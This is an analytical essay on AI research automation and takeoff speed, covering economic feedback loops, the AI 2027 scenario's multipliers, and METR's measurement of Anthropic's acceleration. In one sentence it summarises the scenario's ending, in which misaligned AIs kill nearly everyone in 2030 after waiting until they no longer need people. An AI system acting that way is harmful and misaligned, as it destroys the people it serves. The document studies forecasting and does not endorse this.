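*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Real rounds of improvement take time, so six years is better understood as the point by which growth would be extremely fast. Davidson and colleagues find that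 bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition for a single company or a whole economy. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1:

1. **Software.** Better AI finds better algorithms, which improve the AI. Its estimated strength was about 0.56.
2. **Training.** Better AI earns money that pays for training compute and data, which improve the next model directly.
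3. **Research.** Better AI earns money that pays for experimental and inference compute, which help to find better algorithms.

They have not yet estimated the second and third channels, but their other numbers allow a rough attempt. Let *m* be the growth in a company's budget from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If more training compute has the effect they assume, the training channel has a strength of 6.5 × *m*, leaving out data. The research channel is about two-thirds as strong if computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate. The condition becomes

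0.56 + 6.5*m* + 4.3*m* > 1

so *m* has to be above roughly 4 percent. If each point makes research only 3 percent more productive instead of 9, the software channel falls to about 0.2 and *m* has to be above 7 percent.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain the 16 points used in the earlier calculation, so revenue at the typical company grew by at least 7 percent per point. If better models caused all of that growth, and budgets grew in step with revenue, the economic loop would already be strong enough, or nearly strong enough, to keep progress accelerating.

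There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions. Revenue also grows when customers discover models that already exist, or when a company hires more salespeople. Budgets depend mostly on outside investors, who pay for what they expect AI to earn and may change their minds. The calculation also assumes that a company can buy more chips without driving up the price, which may be true of one company but not of all of them at once.

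The condition also doesn't determine how fast a takeoff would be. An AI can use a better algorithm within days, but money a company earns this year may not become working chips until next year or later. Cunningham and colleagues focus on the software loop partly for this reason. A takeoff that depended on the economic loop could still accelerate, but over years rather than weeks.

Spending also can't keep tripling for long. If a company spent $50 billion in one year and tripled its spending annually, after seven years it would be spending almost as much as the whole world now produces. For spending to keep tripling, AI would have to make the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues list "running out of GDP" among the best arguments against an acceleration. So far, AI's measured effect on total output is small. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten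 reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years.

### How fast the hardware is growing

The world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles about every seven months. That is faster than Binder's fully automated economy grows, and people are achieving it with ordinary factories. Better chips account for part of the growth. The rest is possible because AI is still a small part of the economy and can draw workers, electricity and money from other industries.

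AI capacity can't keep growing this fast once it uses a large share of the electricity supply. If chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient every year, capacity that grows 3.3-fold a year needs about 2.4 times as much electricity each year. At that rate, a country that used 3 percent of its electricity for AI would be using more than 90 percent after four years. Well before then, AI could grow only about as fast as the power supply. Hossenfelder makes the same point about components.

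Local opposition can stop growth earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over the past three years, developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion. The largest American technology companies together spend several times that amount in a year, so the cancellations have not stopped the boom, and developers can often build elsewhere. But delaying a data centre also delays the revenue that would have paid for the next one.

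China's position shows how hard it is to replace a missing part of the chip supply chain. Export controls prevent ASML from selling its most advanced machines to Chinese customers. Chinese chipmakers have not yet caught up with TSMC, despite years of effort and plenty of money and engineers.

But the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months, so good software can partly make up for scarce chips. A superintelligent engineer might also learn to make the missing machines much faster than China's engineers have, but it would still have to build and test them, with parts from suppliers that might not exist yet.

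## How the AI 2027 scenario deals with the hurdles

A forecast with dates has to estimate how many months each hurdle adds. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeoff almost month by month, and its published supplements give the numbers behind it. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that can do all of the company's coding by March 2027 and is superintelligent by December. In 2028 robots start building more robots. In the ending the team considered more likely, AIs whose goals differ from ours kill nearly everyone in 2030.

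The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for the takeoff, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower.

### Dividing human years by a speed-up

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from an AI that does all the coding and estimate how long people alone, with a fixed stock of hardware, would need to reach each further stage. They then divide each estimate by a multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI's help than without it.

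| Stage | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Years to the next stage for people alone | Median time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research | 25 | 19 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | 250 | 95 | 2 months |
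| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 | | |

The first stage would take four years at human speed, almost ten months at 5 times that speed, and less than two months at 25 times. Because the AI improves during the work, the speedup rises from 5 to 25, and the stage would take just under five months. The 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher lowers the median to about four months.

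The 19 years in the next row come from a calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field will have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher. They guess that people would need five more years to make AI as good as the company's best researcher, which would increase total research by half, from 10 years to 15. The next jump is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by half twice more, to about 34 years, which takes another 19 years.

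The calculation therefore allows for ideas getting harder to find. But if the first jump took ten years instead of five, the second would take 60 instead of 19, and this stage would last eleven months instead of four. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 80 percent range is 2.3 to 380 human years for this stage and 2.4 to a million for the last stage.

The five-year guess also implies a return to research *r* of about 4, whereas Davidson's latest estimate at the time was 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Davidson mostly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old models, which misses abilities that the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. They point out that Magnus Carlsen would not play chess as well as the top programs even if he studied for billions of years. This is a good reason to expect a figure above 1.2, but Davidson had already doubled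 his estimate to allow for new abilities, and the chess example doesn't show that the right figure is 4.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

In the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because experiments would still have to run on limited compute. They reached the factor of 5 by guessing how much research would speed up from each way that fast coding could save chips, then multiplying the guesses. For example, giving all the chips to the most valuable project for a while might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and wasting fewer runs might add a factor of 1.2 to 2.

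They tried three methods for the multiplier of 25. Multiplying separate guesses again gave 417, which they set aside because it "feels too high". The other two started from surveys and gave 26 and 24. The 26 has four parts:

1. **Speed.** Researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own time. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median guess was that a tenth of the computing power would leave 60 percent of their speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for frontier research and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth, which makes research about 7 times as fast. (Their formula actually gives 26 percent, or nearly 8 times.)
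2. **Numbers.** They estimated by brainstorming that 30 times as many researchers would triple the pace.
3. **Talent.** Every copy is as good as the company's best researcher, which adds a factor of 2.5. This comes from a survey of eight people who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
4. **Blind spots.** Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, which roughly halves the result. They call this a wild guess.

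If Kokotajlo and Lifland had kept the poll's 60 percent, the result would have been about 50. The agreement between 26 and 24 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for talent. The estimate of 24 is based on answers from five current or former employees of AI companies, which averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that average because the question had covered all AI progress rather than software alone, and then multiplied by the 2.5.

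These figures assume an answer to the disputed question of how well researchers can replace chips. Thirty times the speed and thirty times the numbers make 900 times the labour, which in this estimate gives a 21-fold speed-up before any gain in talent. The Cobb-Douglas formula with Ho and Whitfill's labour weight of a third would give about 10-fold. If the ceiling on the speed-up from labour were 4-fold, as some estimates from other industries suggest, more labour could never get the company to 25-fold.

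### Research taste

The two highest multipliers depend on what AI researchers call taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. An AI that gets ten times as much out of each experiment makes ten times as much progress with the same chips. The eight people in the talent survey thought the best researchers' taste produced about 3.25 times as much progress as the median researcher's. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by 3.25 twice and got about 250. The last increase, to 2,000, is a rough estimate based on the 250 figure.

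The AI 2027 forecasters see no sign that human research taste levels off near the top, so they expect that AI could go well beyond it. That is plausible, but some of the difference between researchers may come from the best ones getting more chips and better colleagues. A survey of differences between people also cannot show how quickly an AI's taste would improve once it surpassed the best human's. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario, that nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's taste improves as models become more capable.

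Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, have since cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in taste on tasks with checkable answers. However, the agents whose papers got low grades in the NeurIPS study failed at judgements that no program could check.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use taste to answer the argument from Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster. An AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the pace, because the team would have fewer experiments to code. This argument holds for any work that better choices make unnecessary, but not for a step that every round needs, such as training the next model.

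### Data and training time

Kokotajlo and Lifland admit in the supplement that nobody has an easy way to tell good research from bad when training an AI, and that this "could be a huge conceptual blocker". They give a 30 percent chance that the step from AI coder to AI researcher needs a scientific advance rather than more engineering, and they guess that people would make that advance in about five years. Their main evidence is that game-playing AI got past several similar barriers in about a decade.

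With the same multipliers, those five years shrink to six months. This is the weakest step in the supplement, because it applies a single multiplier to every kind of work. A superhuman coder might well make ordinary research five times as fast, since it involves a lot of coding. If progress depends on finding out how to reward good judgement, faster coding may help much less. Lifland later acknowledged that the team's newer model still assumes data improves in step with algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would push the dates back a bit.

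The original calculation also left out the time needed to retrain a model with each new algorithm, the generation time that Ord considers decisive. The team added training runs to its model in August 2026, and the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, also allowed a 25 percent chance that unknown sequential steps would stretch the path from automated coding to expert-level AI to at least six months.

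### Robots come last

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates the bottlenecks to AI progress, such as compute, from the bottlenecks to automating the economy, such as the time it takes to build factories. Sceptics who take both seriously expect a takeoff that lasts decades, because they think AI has to improve chip factories before it can improve much further itself. The scenario removes this dependence with a software-only explosion, so its takeoff calculation doesn't include factories.

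This order strengthens the scenario. OpenBrain doesn't need robots to reach superintelligence, so the mutual dependence of robots and mines cannot stop it before then. Leaving out better chips also makes the calculation conservative in one respect, and Lifland shortens his own takeoff forecast to allow for them.

The robot build-up has much less support. The stage-by-stage arithmetic stops at superintelligence, so the speed of industrial growth in 2028 is the team's judgement about what superintelligent planners could do while the United States and China race each other. In Binder's later model, electricity generation takes about four years to double at first. The AIs in the story wait until 2030, when they can manage without people, but that still gives them only two years for the build-up.

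### titotal and Lambert

The best-known criticism is about when the story's takeoff begins. titotal, the physicist who tested the claim about the falling apple, examined the separate model that predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive. One version of that model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the model predicts a superhuman coder within that time, no matter how long a time horizon the job requires. *The practical value of flawed models*, which praises the critique but defends the use of such forecasts, calls this curve's weirdness "unjustified". Lifland told AXRP that the team had picked the 10 percent figure because it seemed roughly reasonable.

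titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, found that a revised version met some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland accepted several points and changed the model, but thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also welcomes the challenge but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

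The team also discovered that the timelines model had left out one of the hurdles, that improvements get harder to find as research advances. It assumed that doubling researchers' productivity with AI would double the pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced it in December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it projected smaller speed-ups before that point. The takeoff supplement had avoided this mistake by estimating separately how many years each stage would take humans.

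In the 2025 Interconnects post *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert objects to the multipliers themselves. He argues that research could speed up a hundredfold only if efficient code and quick implementation were all it lacked. In his experience, it depends much more on looking through data and following hunches. While building a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that optimizing a single score would not have produced.

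This is a good reason to doubt that coding alone will speed a company up very much. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree, since they give a superhuman coder only a fivefold speedup. For larger speedups, they assume the AI has acquired the judgement Lambert describes. He doubts that training on checkable tasks will teach it, and in 2025 neither side had much evidence. Lambert also predicted no obvious acceleration, which looks wrong now that METR has estimated that the pace at Anthropic doubled.

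### Behind schedule, then ahead

The scenario gives dates, so readers can check its predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. In April an outside scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. By August AI Futures Project put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace.

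In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. If half of all progress comes from more training compute, as the takeoff supplement assumes, AI must have been speeding up software progress by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.9 in the scenario by the end of 2026. The whole team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

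Mowshowitz also finds progress several months ahead of the scenario and sees no clear bottleneck, although Anthropic had METR's analysis of the bottlenecks redacted. Naam, writing six weeks before METR published, found that the real world looked nothing like AI 2027. They disagree partly because Naam did not have METR's estimate. They also disagree about what to count, because Naam thinks that scores can rise while the feedback loop remains too weak to sustain itself. If so, a company could be ahead of the scenario's timeline in 2026 and still never reach what the scenario depicts for 2027.

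### Explanations or parameters?

AI 2027 accounts for the hurdles in its forecast. Nearly every one reduces a multiplier or adds years of human work, and readers who disagree with a number can change it and see what happens to the date. This supplies the premise that Good and Chalmers left out. But the team mostly estimates how long a hurdle would last, and says much less about how the AI would get past it. The multipliers and human-only years in the original table are all estimates, based on small surveys, formulas applied to guesses, and what a disclaimer added in December 2025 calls "intuitive judgment".

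The later revisions show how much freedom this leaves. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought the job would require from three years to one. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration the team inferred in November. The model was too cautious that time, but an error that large shows that it could also be too aggressive.

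The newer model at least makes it clearer what to measure. Its condition for self-sustaining acceleration, like that of Cunningham and colleagues, compares the research effort that better software adds with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The team estimates that difficulty from the history of AI since the 2010s. The added research effort depends on how quickly research taste improves, which they estimate from surveys of researchers and from how fast AI moved through the human range in other fields.

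## What has been measured as AI takes over AI research

Outsiders can test an AI company's models, but they can't see how much faster the company works because of them. For most of 2026 they had to rely on figures the companies chose to publish, and most of those measured activity, such as the amount of code written. In August, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, which led to the most detailed outside measurement so far.

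### More code and more agents

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because Claude writes much of the code and line counts measure quantity rather than quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR finds that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output under all the standard economic models he tried. For example, if code and all other research work count equally in a Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about wordiness is easy to doubt, since an agent may write ten lines where an engineer would have written three.

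People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on the question. Technical workers surveyed in May by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but the median respondent felt three times as fast. One likely reason is that people use AI for many small tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

The same month, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models could not yet automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although research could speed up substantially long before that.

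The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding rose a hundredfold, which is also a measure of activity. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. This coding use draws on the same research budget as experiments, which may partly explain why experiments per researcher rose so much less than AI use in the figures Naam cites.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

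The outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. The team did not try out the unreleased models itself.

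The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old pace. The newer internal models continue the faster trend, and including them raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9.

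The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

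When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the new pace look faster than it is.

Most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They also had evidence beyond the benchmarks, but the public version omits most of it.

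### How much of it was AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI progress has sped up this much before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Apparently, one good new method can nearly double the pace by itself. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's latest doubling came on top of that faster rate.

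In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers other explanations for Anthropic's jump, including that the company was catching up with competitors and that it had made a one-time increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Catching up is harder to rule out, and it would fit the lower estimate for all developers.

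AI may have helped by making experiments quicker to code. In the interviews, one researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because coding an idea took a day or two, and that with AI they now try many more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

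This share doesn't measure speed. If the work Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the gain under Amdahl's formula would have been at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. METR's estimate implies a larger gain from AI two months later, so much of that gain probably came from work that people still led.

Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The share of research Claude leads grew more than 26-fold in six months, which it cannot do again. Future growth depends on whether the remaining work resembles what Claude already leads. If that work is mostly choosing what to study, the early growth is a poor guide to later growth.

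### Tadepalli's calculation

If researchers try many more ideas, somebody has to supply the chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR credits AI with progress that came from those chips. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. The calculation then goes as follows:

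1. With the same chips, software progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46 times as fast.
2. Each chip is now worth more to the company, because more ideas are waiting for a test. If the price of computing power stays constant, the formula implies that the company should double its research compute too.
3. The extra compute speeds up progress by a further 2^0.45, or 1.37 times. Multiplying 1.46 by 1.37 gives 2.
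4. On a logarithmic scale, AI has contributed 55 percent of this doubling and compute 45 percent. Applied to METR's 80 percent, that gives AI 44 percent of the acceleration and research compute 36 percent. The other 20 percent remains unexplained, as in METR's estimate.

Anthropic's pace of progress rose by about 90 percent, and the dispute is over how much of that increase came from AI. AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 if it accounted for 80 percent of the increase, or about 1.4 if it accounted for 44 percent.

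METR's finding about training compute does not rebut Tadepalli's argument. Final training runs are a minority of research spending, as Denain and Wu found, so a company can run far more experiments without the compute for those runs growing any faster.

But Tadepalli infers the rise in research compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's records. Anthropic's total spending on compute did grow quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But steady growth at that rate was already part of the old pace, so research compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, but a single snapshot cannot show whether growth changed.

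The price of chips matters too. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's own calculation that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of extra compute rises about two and a half times with every doubling, which is steep. But a company that has to take chips away from paying customers does face rising costs, so AI's true share may well lie between 44 and 80 percent.

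The disagreement is partly about how to divide credit between AI and the added chips. If Anthropic added chips because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, the chips would have achieved much less without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. This method works for predicting Anthropic's progress while it can keep buying chips, but it is wrong for judging whether a software-only explosion is possible, because in that case the extra chips would not exist.

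The answer also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. If Tadepalli is right, it is less clear that Anthropic has met the second condition.

### Progress with the chips held fixed

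Even Tadepalli's lower figure is for a company whose stock of chips was growing several-fold each year. Nobody has observed what happens when a leading company gives AI more of the research without buying more chips.

A rough estimate using Greenblatt's formula suggests that progress would probably slow down once the company stopped adding chips. The formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, instead of Ho and Whitfill's third, so the return to research has to be above 1.8 for progress to sustain its own acceleration on fixed chips. Only the top of the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates reaches that. The conclusion fails if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, as Davidson argues. Anthropic's record cannot settle that question, because its algorithms and its chips improved at the same time.

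### The bottlenecks METR could not describe

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence available about the real-world hurdles, because people with access to Anthropic's internal data should have seen some sign if diminishing returns, scarce experiments or poor data were about to stop progress there.

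It matters why the hurdles did not stop progress. Barlark quotes a researcher METR interviewed as saying they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code. METR also expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this but thinks the reason is that Anthropic can buy or reassign more chips. If so, the company is avoiding a shortage by spending money, and a more intelligent machine has not yet had to find a way around one. Someone who doubts a takeoff can accept all of METR's findings and still ask what will happen when chip factories cannot keep up with demand.

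Readers cannot check the finding. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though how much was "hard to say exactly".

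The full version might not settle the matter either, because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer. That check had a different purpose, but the same kind of figures would be needed to settle the dispute with Tadepalli.

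METR has some reason to be gentle with Anthropic, since it could lose future access if it is critical. It disclosed this, and also that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. There is little sign that METR held back. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

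### Google DeepMind and the public models

Google DeepMind, another heavy user of AI, reported in October that it had not seen the speedup that would be expected if AI accelerated research in general. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

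Soon afterwards, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview from the end of November, which The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant the term in the weak sense, that AI helps to build its successors.

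Both statements can be true if the help arrived in the weeks between them, or if AI's help only made up for improvements getting harder to find. In the second case, progress would have slowed without AI, so a steady index would hide a large contribution. But AI would only have kept up the pace, as Naam suspected at Anthropic, without starting an explosion. Either way, the October report shows that AI can write most of a company's code without any visible acceleration.

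Tests of public models also show fast progress. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models reached time horizons of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

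That is about a fifth faster than the doubling every 131 days that Tadepalli used in his simulations, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because METR has changed its tasks. The speed-up is much smaller than the one at Anthropic and closer to the estimate of 1.4 for all developers. Public models trail internal ones, so some of the recent acceleration may not have reached them yet.

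Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A company could double its pace on those tasks while its models' judgement about open-ended research improved no faster than before. The graders of the two NeurIPS papers found that judgement was the weak point. But Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. That makes it less likely that the gains will stay limited to work a program can check, though it doesn't show that hard-to-score work is improving as quickly.

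### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger change in what researchers can do. Her argument has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two and a half to three times as fast for overall progress to double. The figure is three if algorithms normally account for half of progress, and two and a half if they account for two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
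2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help just to maintain it, so the gain today may be about tenfold.

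Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She notes that this figure agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

The agreement is weak support. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people who feel faster at their own tasks may not be producing that much more research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a much stricter test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having staff who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour. The post calls even that very unlikely for the models of the time.

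Tadepalli's argument also weakens the second step. If Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion to what AI added, labour and compute both rose, so a threefold speed-up in algorithms requires researchers to be only three times as productive, instead of nine. That estimate would still need some allowance for harder ideas. Cotra's figure of ten therefore depends on compute for experiments having grown no faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes.

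From this starting point, she concludes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This holds only if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on this compounding. Each row starts in October 2026 at twice the old pace, and a "year's worth" is the progress Anthropic used to make in a year.

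| Effect of each further year's worth of progress on the pace | Months the next four take | Pace in April 2027, compared with the old one | When the sum runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 | never |
| Raises it by a fifth | 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5 | 2.4 | after 3 years |
| Adds the old pace once more | 6, 4, 3, 2.4 | 3 | never |
| Doubles it | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8 | 4 | after 1 year |

The last row is Yudkowsky's old series of ever-faster doublings, applied to research instead of chips. It too would stop speeding up once rounds of training and testing could not get any shorter.

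Cotra's own third step is a reason to doubt the last row. If researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep the pace at double, better models have to meet that growing need before they can speed up research any further. The threshold of 15 percent per index point is based on this condition. A twelvefold gain over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 would have met the threshold, but Anthropic's staff were describing a model stronger than Opus 4.8, so the same gain has to be spread over more points.

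A doubled pace in one year fits every row of the table equally well. A second measurement in the spring of 2027 would be more informative because the rows would differ by then. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so that measurement could probably distinguish a pace of 4 from a pace of 2, but not 2.4 from 2.
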